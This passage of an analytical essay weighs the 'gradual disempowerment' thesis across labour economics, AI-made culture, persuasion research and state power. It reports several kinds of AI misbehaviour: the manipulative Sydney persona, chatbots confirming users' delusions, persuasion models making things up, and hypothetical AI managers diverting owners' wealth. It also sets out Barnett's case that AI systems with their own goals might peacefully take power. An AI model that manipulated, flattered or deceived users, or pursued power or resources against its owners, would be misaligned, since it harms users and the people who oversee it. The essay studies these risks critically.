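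Barnett goes further than Davidson, because he thinks peaceful disempowerment could be good even if AI systems have goals of their own. When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compared humans to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who lost relative power but didn't necessarily live worse, while most other people gained. AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. If so, he argued, people should let them grow up and pursue their own aims, as parents do with children, as long as this stays peaceful and lawful.

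Another forum member, Ian Turner, asked what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett pointed to property, since retired people already live on what they own. Turner replied that if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than humans, they would eventually own all of it, and he asked whether chimpanzees could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett's best point was that every individual already lives among people who could easily overpower them, and the law usually prevents it. But those laws also protect the people who enforce them. AI systems might want secure property among themselves without extending it to humans, although some of the weaker systems might worry that they could be excluded next.

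Barnett's moral argument may also count against supporting people. If the interests of AI systems count as much as human interests, then the land and energy that keep one person alive might support many AI minds, and an impartial judge could decide that keeping people alive is a poor use of those resources. Duvenaud expects something like this, and told 80,000 Hours that keeping a "legacy human" around would start to look irresponsible. Barnett relies on the law to prevent this, so his case depends on whoever controls the law after the handover still having a reason to protect people.

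## The economy without human labour

Kulveit and colleagues cite two American figures to support their claim that the economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Humans therefore drive most of both demand and supply.

### The two figures in 2026

Consumer spending has held up, at about 68% of GDP in 2025. Labour's share has fallen, though how far depends on the measure. Workers received 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, 2026). Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of the country's total income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which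 workers got less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

None of these numbers is directly comparable with the 60%, which covers the whole economy and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. The business figure leaves out government, where pay makes up most of measured output, and the national income figure leaves out the self-employed. So labour's share did not drop from 60% to 50% in the two years after the paper appeared. AI is not the obvious cause of the decline, much of which came in the 2000s. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, and lists AI only as a possible recent factor.

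Between 2000 and 2025, labour's share of business output fell by about ten percentage points, while consumer spending rose slightly as a share of GDP, from about 66%. Dividends, pensions, government benefits and borrowing made up the difference. Kulveit's group expects households to lose spending power as labour's share declines, unless redistribution reaches an unprecedented scale. Households haven't lost spending power yet, but most still live mainly on wages, so the last 25 years are only a weak test of this prediction.

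### Four pressures to automate

Kulveit's group names four pressures that would push firms to keep replacing people. One is competition, which also drives Critch's production web.

AI workers are also easy to copy. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, while another copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. That changes what skill is worth, because scarce skills command high pay only while nobody can quickly produce more of them. But *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites an estimate that ten times as many AI agents produce only three to five times as much, with output growing as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. The estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use many agents at once.

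Regulation favours machines too. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, the worker pays the same again, and minimum wages and safety rules add further costs. Governments have started to regulate AI models, so the "regulatory vacuum" that Kulveit's group described is too strong a term for late 2026. But safety rules for models add little to the price of an hour of machine work.

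Firms and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call one version of this the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also stops producing the experts who would later check the machines. The damage takes a long time to show. If careers last 35 years and a profession stops hiring beginners, about 86% of its members are still there after five years, and they are more experienced on average than before. A shortage of experts would give firms a reason to resume training, though each would rather hire someone a rival had trained. Catalini, Hui and Wu also think AI could speed up learning through simulated practice.

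### Why wages might rise before they collapse

Kulveit's group illustrates the transition with a wage curve based on Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh model work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Because the economy needs all the tasks, cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable.

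A small example reproduces the curve. Suppose an economy has one worker and ten machines. Machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, and in those tasks a machine is as productive as a person. The worker does the rest. If one task is a poor substitute for another, a standard formula gives

output = 1 ÷ (a²/10 + (1 − a)²).

Competition sets the wage at what a little extra labour would add to output, which is (1 − a)² × output², where a is the share of tasks that machines can do. Once that share passes 10/11, the tasks left to the worker are no longer scarce, and the worker adds only as much to output as an eleventh machine would.

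| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of the tasks and has lost nearly all of its gains by 90%, before automation is complete. With 100 machines, the peak comes later, at about 90%, and is much higher, at around 30 times the starting wage. The wage then falls more steeply and is back where it started by about 99%.

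Labour's share falls with each row of the table, even while wages are rising. A worker whose pay has more than quadrupled might reasonably see no problem, even though the next few advances in automation will wipe out the gain. Recent American data don't resemble the rising part of the curve. Hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

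Wages collapse in the version Kulveit's group uses because it assumes that the fraction of tasks left to people reaches zero within a fixed time. Korinek and Suh also considered cases in which automation is slow enough that people always have work to do, and in those cases wages may rise forever. Some work might also stay with people because customers want a person to do it, as with live music or the priesthood. No one knows how much of the economy such work could support.

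### When human-only firms vanish at once

Korinek and Suh's model has tasks but no firms. Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, add firms and find that workers can lose their jobs gradually or suddenly. They distinguish competence, meaning how well people or AI systems do tasks, from coordination, meaning how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows.

One model's example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators are weak at both but help everyone work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, so a low average in either skill pulls it down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers reaches 5. A team of specialists can therefore outperform an AI system that is better overall than any one of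 them. When AI of roughly average human ability arrives, nobody loses a job, but the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because copies of the AI expand supply and push down prices.

To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the pay that people could get elsewhere and then improve the AI in two ways. In the first, the AI already coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators, and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually sheds its specialists and has none left once the AI's skills reach about 3.3. In the second, the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, when firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper than firms made up of people and the specialists all lose their jobs at once.

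In general, the outcome depends on whether people and AI are more productive together or apart. If mixed firms do best, they gradually reduce the human share. If separate firms do best, human-only firms survive until AI-only firms produce more per dollar, then disappear.

Suppose a human-only firm makes 6 units per worker, and nobody will work there for less than $30. An AI-only firm makes 3 units per agent, and each agent costs $16. The human firm can match the AI firm's price while paying its workers 6 × 16/3 = $32, so it survives. When agents cost $15, it can pay exactly $30. When they cost $14, it can pay only $28, and everyone leaves. Employment stays the same until then, so the early sign of the collapse is the fall in wages towards the minimum that workers will accept.

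In the model, an industry can also go through both stages, with slow losses inside mixed firms followed by a sudden one as AI systems learn to work together. The early pace of a gradual loss of influence might therefore be a poor guide to its later pace. Imas and colleagues present these results as consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts. Real industries also have long contracts and regulators, which would spread out a sudden change. In the model, specialists can keep jobs in small markets even when AI is somewhat better at everything, as long as their wages are low enough compared with the cost of computing. Imas and colleagues don't say what happens if AI keeps improving after that.

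### Who would own the machines

Even if workers earned nothing, it would not follow that humans as a whole would lose economic influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from the first to the second, but the argument works only if the income goes to something other than people. Davidson objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people.

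Davidson also considered what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Suppose an AI worker earns $1 an hour and costs 20 cents an hour to run. Anyone can make more copies, and competition would drive the wage down to about 20 cents, so the AI could save nothing. If some AI systems still earned more than they cost to run, governments could tax the difference. He accepted that most people own little capital and that this would concentrate economic power in a small group of humans, but that is different from all humans losing it.

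Kulveit replied that it would be hard to own a share of everything while technology transformed the economy. He referred to a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares human owners to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats began with much of the wealth, but that did not automatically give them a share of the new industries, and the new fortunes went mostly to industrialists.

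The comparison with Britain's landed aristocrats is useful, but it falls short of human disempowerment. The aristocrats stayed very rich for most of the nineteenth century, and some did well out of coal, railways and city land. The industrialists who overtook them were also people. For humanity to be in the aristocrats' position, AI systems would have to own the new fortunes. Davidson also pointed out that human investors would have AI advisers, while the aristocrats had only their stewards.

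Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, gave a modern example: most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice was. Anthropic has since filed to list its shares, but much of the growth in its value had already gone to earlier investors. A critic replied that such investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and that they favour wealthy, well-connected humans over other humans, which again concentrates power without taking it away from humanity.

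The discussion also covered how secure an income from capital would be. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may go hungry. If everyone lived on capital, everyone would be in the pensioners' position and depend entirely on governments to enforce property rights. Davidson suggested that the state could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Paying each American $40,000 a year at a 4% return would take $1 million per person, or about $340 trillion in all. American households owned less than $200 trillion in 2025. The scheme would need a much richer economy, which full automation might provide.

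Kulveit also doubted that income collected in people's names would stay under their control. British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings set many of the charges and spent the proceeds, but today's king has almost no say over either. A commenter objected that kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, not through gradual inattention. That is a good objection to the analogy, but not to the underlying point that someone can legally own an income without deciding how it is spent.

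### A leak of 2% a year

Suppose all wealth starts out serving ends that humans chose, and every year 2% of it shifts permanently to other ends. After fifty years the share left is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%,

and after a century it is 13%. If total wealth grows by 5% a year, the part that still serves human ends is nevertheless about four times as large after fifty years as it was at the start, so this would be relative disempowerment.

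Human owners' share of the economy would keep shrinking only if the wealth diverted from them were reinvested and stayed out of human hands. Ordinary waste wouldn't have this effect. Catalini and colleagues describe AI agents using up real resources on output that scores well on whatever the firm measures but that nobody wanted. Firms would deploy such agents without checking them, because each firm gains from the speed while others share the cost of failures. But a firm that wastes 2% of its resources every year still uses the other 98% for its owners, so their share doesn't keep falling.

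Delegation could do this if AI managers kept reinvesting profits in projects their owners didn't choose and couldn't evaluate, much as somewhat misaligned AI systems do in Davidson's scenario. Kulveit's group expects firms to leave more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI, and shoppers to follow its recommendations. Owners might not notice this happening. In Anthropic's experiment with trading agents, people whose agents got worse prices rated their deals just as fair as other participants did.

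AI systems could also come to own wealth. Davidson saw no competitive pressure for this, because an owner can let an AI earn as much as possible without supervision and still collect the profits. He thought it might happen anyway if people came to sympathise with AI systems and gave them rights. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American statutes could allow a limited liability company to continue after its last human member leaves, with software making its decisions. Such a company could own property and reinvest its earnings with no human owner to claim them.

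A leak also has to outpace whatever brings the wealth back. Suppose that each year shareholders, courts or tax authorities recover 1% of the wealth that has leaked. The human share then heads towards one third instead of zero, because it settles where the two flows balance:

recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + leak rate) = 1/3.

If owners recover 10% a year, their share settles at about 83%. A small loss with no recovery is therefore worse in the long run than a much larger one that people can partly reverse. The outcome depends mostly on whether owners, and the states that enforce their claims, remain able to take wealth back.

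### The labour market in 2026

Young workers provide the clearest signs that AI is displacing people. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Imas and colleagues report estimates from several studies that range from 7.7% to 19%. Most of the drop came from firms hiring fewer beginners. Starting pay fell by 4.2%, while employment and pay for senior staff held steady or rose.

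In October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A firm can hire fewer graduates without shrinking if it keeps its existing staff for longer. Other causes are possible, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

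Other evidence is also mixed. Chatbots had almost no effect on average hours or earnings, and only 3% to 7% of the time they saved turned into higher pay. The pay figure predates the spread of AI agents, so it may be out of date. Startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than others of the same age, and have proportionally fewer beginners and managers. Freelancers on online platforms lost work and income. Imas, Koh and Legg attribute this to freelancers working alone, which means AI doesn't have to match the coordination of a team.

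EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a study that an MIT working group on generative AI published in April, covering more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where the companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills that the jobs required. A sample of 20-odd companies can't show how common this shift is, and it could be good or bad for workers. Supervisors may have more say over the result than the people who used to do the work.

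This is still far from a fall in human economic influence. American productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, exactly its average since 1947, so by mid-2026 AI had not visibly changed the pace of the economy. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but one fast quarter doesn't establish a trend. The income that workers lost went mostly to shareholders, who are people or institutions, such as pension funds, that hold shares for people. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter.

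A shift from human to AI control might not appear in these statistics. National accounts treat a company's profits as belonging to its owners, whoever or whatever decides how to spend them. If an AI manager spent a company's earnings on data centres that its shareholders neither wanted nor understood, the accounts would still record strong profits and rising investment. Counting human supervisors might not reveal the shift either. In an August 2026 position paper, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for their approval, and that long use of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

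## Culture made and spread by AI

People learn many of their wants from those around them, and increasingly from machines, so human owners could keep collecting every company's profits and still spend the money on things that harm them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat culture as a separate way for people to lose influence. They include beliefs, practices and values in culture, as well as art and media.

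### Ideas that need people

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who apply evolutionary theory to culture. People copy recipes, rituals and political beliefs from one another, and whatever they copy more often becomes more common. A belief can spread this way without being true or good for anyone. Some practices spread because they help, such as a good way of storing grain or settling a feud. Others spread by exploiting people's fears or compulsions, as a parasite exploits its host.

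Until now, a cultural practice survived only if people copied it. Communities with useful practices tended to prosper and pass them on, while practices that ruined their followers died out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to natural selection, which protects animal welfare to some extent without aiming at it, because an animal that is always hungry or in pain seldom leaves many offspring.

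The protection is weak. Smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit, yet it spread around the world, partly because it usually kills them decades after they have passed on the habit. Tobacco companies, which don't suffer the health effects, also recruited smokers. Still, even Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, called this a great point and agreed that the constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

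### A change in what spreads

The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still had to create the works, and other people had to want them. AI can make cultural works, choose among them and pass them on. People have good reasons to let it, since it is cheap, adapts to each user and is more patient than most friends. Once many people use it, those who don't will also miss some of what others are talking about. Kulveit's group expects culture to shift towards whatever AI systems can easily understand and reproduce. Video makers already adapt their work to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and writers may come to do the same for AI readers.

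Some invented numbers show how this loosens the old limit on harm. Suppose each follower of a ruinous practice recruits one person every two years, and the practice ruins a follower after a year and a half on average. Each follower then recruits only three-quarters of a replacement, and the practice dies out. Now suppose that AI systems, which the practice doesn't harm, recruit another 100 people a year. If there are N followers, their number changes each year by

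100 + N/2 − N/1.5,

which is zero when N is 600. The practice now lasts as long as there are new people to recruit, and it ruins 400 of them every year. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues fear ideologies hostile to humanity itself, which used to need a good many living humans to maintain them.

But somebody has to run those AI systems and pay for the computing. If the owners switch them off, the practice dies out as before. So it can last only if the owners gain from it, as tobacco companies did from smoking, or have stopped paying attention.

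The best example of AI's influence on what spreads is a persona called Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations, and journalists wrote about them. In the most famous conversation, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Developers now train later models on text that includes those posts and articles. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, easily start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, and companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent this.

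Sydney's behaviour passed from one model to people, who wrote about it, and then through their text to other models. But people did most of the selecting, because they found Sydney funny and alarming. It is hard to know how much Llama owed to Sydney, since a few lines of prompting can also make a model play Sherlock Holmes, and the training text already included decades of stories about unstable computers. Comparing a model trained on coverage of Sydney with one trained without it would help to settle this. The companies' response also shows that owners can still suppress a persona that models reproduce easily. Kulveit's group presents Sydney only as an early example and accepts that it has done little harm.

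### A change in speed

AI could also speed up cultural change, which would be dangerous even if people remained the only audience and their tastes alone decided what spread. Companies already test versions of a headline or video and keep the one that holds attention longest. With far more computing power, they could find psychological weaknesses faster and produce more polarizing politics and more compelling conspiracy theories. Customs that came to balance competing interests over centuries could give way within a few years to more immediately appealing ones.

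People usually learn to resist attractive falsehoods, as they learned to distrust scam emails, but learning takes time. Suppose a falsehood starts with one believer, and the public needs six months to learn to recognise it. If the number of believers doubles every month, it will reach 64 in that time, but if it doubles every week, it will reach about 67 million.

AI might speed up resistance too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The model changed average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the harm. Telling the model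 to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time.

When participants wrote mock social media posts, those who had heard the case against a theory wrote much more accurate ones, while those who had heard the case for it wrote much the same posts as before. If people behave this way outside experiments, a falsehood could persuade many of them and still spread slowly, but this would not slow its spread if AI systems wrote the posts.

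### Whether the audience stays in charge

Losing influence over culture might not feel like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish as a small part of a culture made mostly by machines.

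Davidson accepted that AI would probably dominate the supply of culture, but he argued that people would still dominate demand because they would still have the money. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while those who chose things that helped them flourish would gain status. Everyone else, including later generations, would copy the people who were flourishing. He did not consider this argument conclusive.

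The decline of smoking suggests that this correction works but is slow. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the government's report on the dangers. Taxes, advertising bans and lawsuits helped bring that down to about 11%, but it took more than half a century. The harm from smoking was also unusually easy to prove. Someone who drifts away from their friends because a companion program is easier company may not look ill, and possibly nobody will connect their isolation to the program.

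Kulveit replied that Davidson was thinking too much like an economist. Economic models usually take people's tastes as given, but culture largely determines those tastes. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore change what people demand. He gave the example of Elon Musk, whose thinking he said can be influenced by anonymous accounts on X run by people in India and Pakistan with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson answered that Musk's ideas had not stopped him from being exceptionally productive, and that culture would not favour an idea that left him addicted to his phone.

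That answer holds only if productivity still matters. Davidson expects AI advisers to invest people's money for them, so an owner could spend all day on the phone and stay rich. As AI gets better at protecting people's wealth, their bad habits do them less financial harm, and others have less reason to stop copying those habits.

Davidson also pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant, replying on Kulveit's behalf, asked why people already produce clickbait, and imagined shareholders owning competing companies whose bots fill social media with clickbait. In that case, human ownership would do little for the audience.

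A more hopeful commenter gave the example of French aristocrats, who read Voltaire even though he mocked people like them, because few writers who flattered them were as witty. If AI makes wit plentiful, the commenter argued, people will no longer have to choose between good writing and writing that is on their side. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that content might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people who preferred it could choose it. This would help readers who know what their options are, but it would help less when a feed chooses for them.

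Davidson also doubted that cultures could change radically while the same people stayed alive. The reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, and that mass immigration can change a culture without anyone dying. Spending much of the day with AI systems might have a similar effect.

### Conversations that people approve of

Both sides need to know whether people recognise when an AI is bad for them. The largest study of this is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They examined 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as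 purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

Researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation with an AI might leave someone less in charge of their own life. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might distort the person's view of reality by persuading them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort a value judgment by pressing them to rank economic need above nature when they don't. Or it might distort an action by drafting a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

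| Kind of distortion | What counts as a severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, severe risk of reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Vulnerability is not itself a distortion, but it makes one more likely. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 with a severe risk of reality distortion and 300,000 with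 severely vulnerable users.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. Usually a user brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the AI agreed emphatically, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the answer. The AI seldom invented the false belief. Other users had the AI write complete messages to a partner or relative, sent them and regretted it, often complaining that "it wasn't me".

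This fits the argument about culture better than a story about a manipulative machine would, because people asked for what they got and liked it. Sharma and his co-authors also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where users had clearly come to believe something false. The share was well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, often because they had already noticed and regretted it. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that participants who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who had heard the case against one.

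If companies trained their models only to win users' approval, they would therefore get more disempowering answers. In practice, developers often train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. With this preference model, which Anthropic had also trained for honesty and harmlessness, disempowering answers became neither much more common, as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, nor much less common.

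In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with new Claude models, but it took several months, so the models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. And as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

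The headline rates are also uncertain. The graders came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the graders wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion. However, the researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who never went back to tell Claude that its advice had been a mistake would not be counted as harmed.

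The study mostly measured what could go wrong in a conversation, using data from one company. It didn't follow people across conversations, so the same rate could mean that many people have one bad conversation or that a few have them constantly. It also looked at individuals, but a society could lose control of its culture even if each person in it stayed well informed and true to their own values. Conversely, a few people with delusions don't change what a whole society believes.

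### Persuading people on purpose

Persuasion experiments better show how much AI can change opinions, because researchers can compare people who talked to an AI with people who didn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the winners of a tournament among 1,154 people, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters picked the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

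Talking to the AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Eight hours of coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters. Models were also more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years.

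The models won by writing more and replying faster. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Models held to human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. These results support an important point in "Gradual Disempowerment", that AI can argue more persuasively than the best humans, and that its advantage comes from producing a lot of text quickly, which machines do easily whether or not the arguments are true.

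But when Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Any effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the slow influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36, or 21 points, for the open conversation.

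Years of small nudges might still add up. If they never faded, covert persuasion at this rate would overtake the open conversation after about 85 weeks. But suppose it fades as fast as the effects in the British experiments, where about 14% remained after ten months. Then about 70% of any change survives each eight weeks, and the total levels off at

0.034 ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations,

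less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. This is quite strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly talk a country out of its opinions. It is weaker evidence against the pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, because the covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, while the Claude conversations mostly went wrong by agreeing with them.

Outside experiments, persuaders also struggle to get people's attention. The economist Karthik Tadepalli found no sign that AI had swayed the 2026 American midterm elections (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign sent voters texts from an AI chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. The polling gap proves little because many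 things decide an election, but the reply rate is better evidence. Tadepalli left out AI that controls what a platform recommends, which may matter more for culture because it doesn't have to win an argument.

These experiments all measured changes in particular opinions or donations, which are only part of cultural change. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also counts shaping people's preferences, building relationships and discovering new ideologies as persuasion. Linch thinks that people understand AI's abilities here much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. An AI companion doesn't have to get people to talk to it, as a canvasser does, because its user starts the conversation and comes back the next day.

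Hackenburg and colleagues worried more about the people who own AI models than about the models steering culture by themselves. Even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. Some humans would then gain influence over culture while most lost it, and governments would have a reason to want a say in that decision.

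## States that no longer depend on their citizens

Governments could limit how AI companies use their influence over culture, but this would help the public only if governments still answered to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments answer to the public partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. Even citizens without a vote can withhold taxes, work slowly or refuse to shoot. By replacing people in these roles, AI could make such resistance harmless to a ruler.

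### What rulers need people for

Most governments raise much of their money from people's work, through taxes on pay and on what workers buy. This gives rulers a reason to want people healthy, educated and employed, and it gives workers something to withhold. Suppose taxes on work supply 80% of a government's revenue. If half the workforce strikes, the government loses 40% of its income. If machines instead do most of the work and companies pay most of the tax, so that taxes on work supply only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%, and it can make up the loss by raising its other taxes by about 6%.

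Soldiers and police come from the population they control. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to put down demonstrations joined the demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within a week. But one officer's refusal is seldom enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

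Some invented numbers show when refusal works. A ruler needs 20 army units to crush a protest, and each unit has a 95% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%,

so the ruler will probably fail. If the ruler has 25 units to choose from, the chance that at least 20 obey is over 99%. A government with troops to spare can therefore survive scattered refusals. It is in danger mainly when one unit's refusal encourages the next, as in Petrograd.

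Machines running the same software would either all follow an order or all refuse it, and the people who control the software would decide which. That could protect citizens if the software reliably refused unlawful orders, since nobody could frighten or bribe it, but a ruler planning a crackdown would first change the software.

Automation would also make it cheaper to watch people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informants in 1989, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Few countries could afford that. A state that used a model to read everyone's messages would need no informants, and it could find the organisers of a protest before any soldier had to decide whether to shoot.

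Kulveit's group expects politicians to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and eventually to explain what the law says. AI might also do much of the work of applying it. There are good reasons to allow this. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. But Collins worries that competition between companies and states could push humans out of decisions completely.

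The people who apply the law can also soften it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief. An automated court that valued them correctly would have hanged more people. But discretion also let all-white juries in the American South acquit white men who had murdered black people, and an impartial machine would have been an improvement. Automated law would enforce good and bad rules alike, so citizens would depend more on being able to change the rules.

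### War, taxes and the vote

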